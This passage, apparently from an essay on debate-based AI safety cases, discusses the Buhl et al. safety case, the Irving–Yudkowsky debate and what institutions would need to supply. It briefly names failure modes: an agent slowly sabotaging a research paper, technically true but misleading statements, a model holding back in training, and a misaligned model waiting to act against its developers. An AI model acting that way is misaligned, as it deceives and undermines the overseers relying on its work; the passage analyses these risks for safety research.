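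In the research scenario, a paper with no false statements could still disclose confidential details or lead the developers to a bad decision. Buhl and colleagues list technically true but subtly misleading statements among the ways their safety case could fail. Debating each action as the agent prepares the paper, and resetting the datacentre afterwards, makes slow sabotage harder. Even with both steps, the guarantee covers only whether the answers are correct, not everything they communicate.

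### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky opened by claiming that superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Irving signaled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's claim could be true even if every theorem about debate is correct. Institutions would have to supply what the proofs leave out. Among other things, they would need judges without consistent blind spots and evidence that the model isn't holding back in training. The company would have to keep retraining the model even when it would be cheaper to stop. Institutions would also have to recognise when a job is no longer low-stakes.

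The sketch that Irving coauthored concedes much of this. It states that nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques, and it covers only a slightly superhuman model. The hope is that such a model, under careful conditions, could do the alignment research needed for more dangerous successors, and that steady progress on the missing pieces is possible. Irving is confident in the research, but when 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time to slow down AI development would be, he answered "Now" and added that it was really some time ago.

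Buhl and colleagues also suggest that a proven limit on the error rate should, in practice, count as substantial evidence that the model isn't severely misaligned. This seems the weakest part of the case for optimism. A model that shares its developers' aims and a model waiting for an opportunity to act against them could both be wrong once in 1,000 uses, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.
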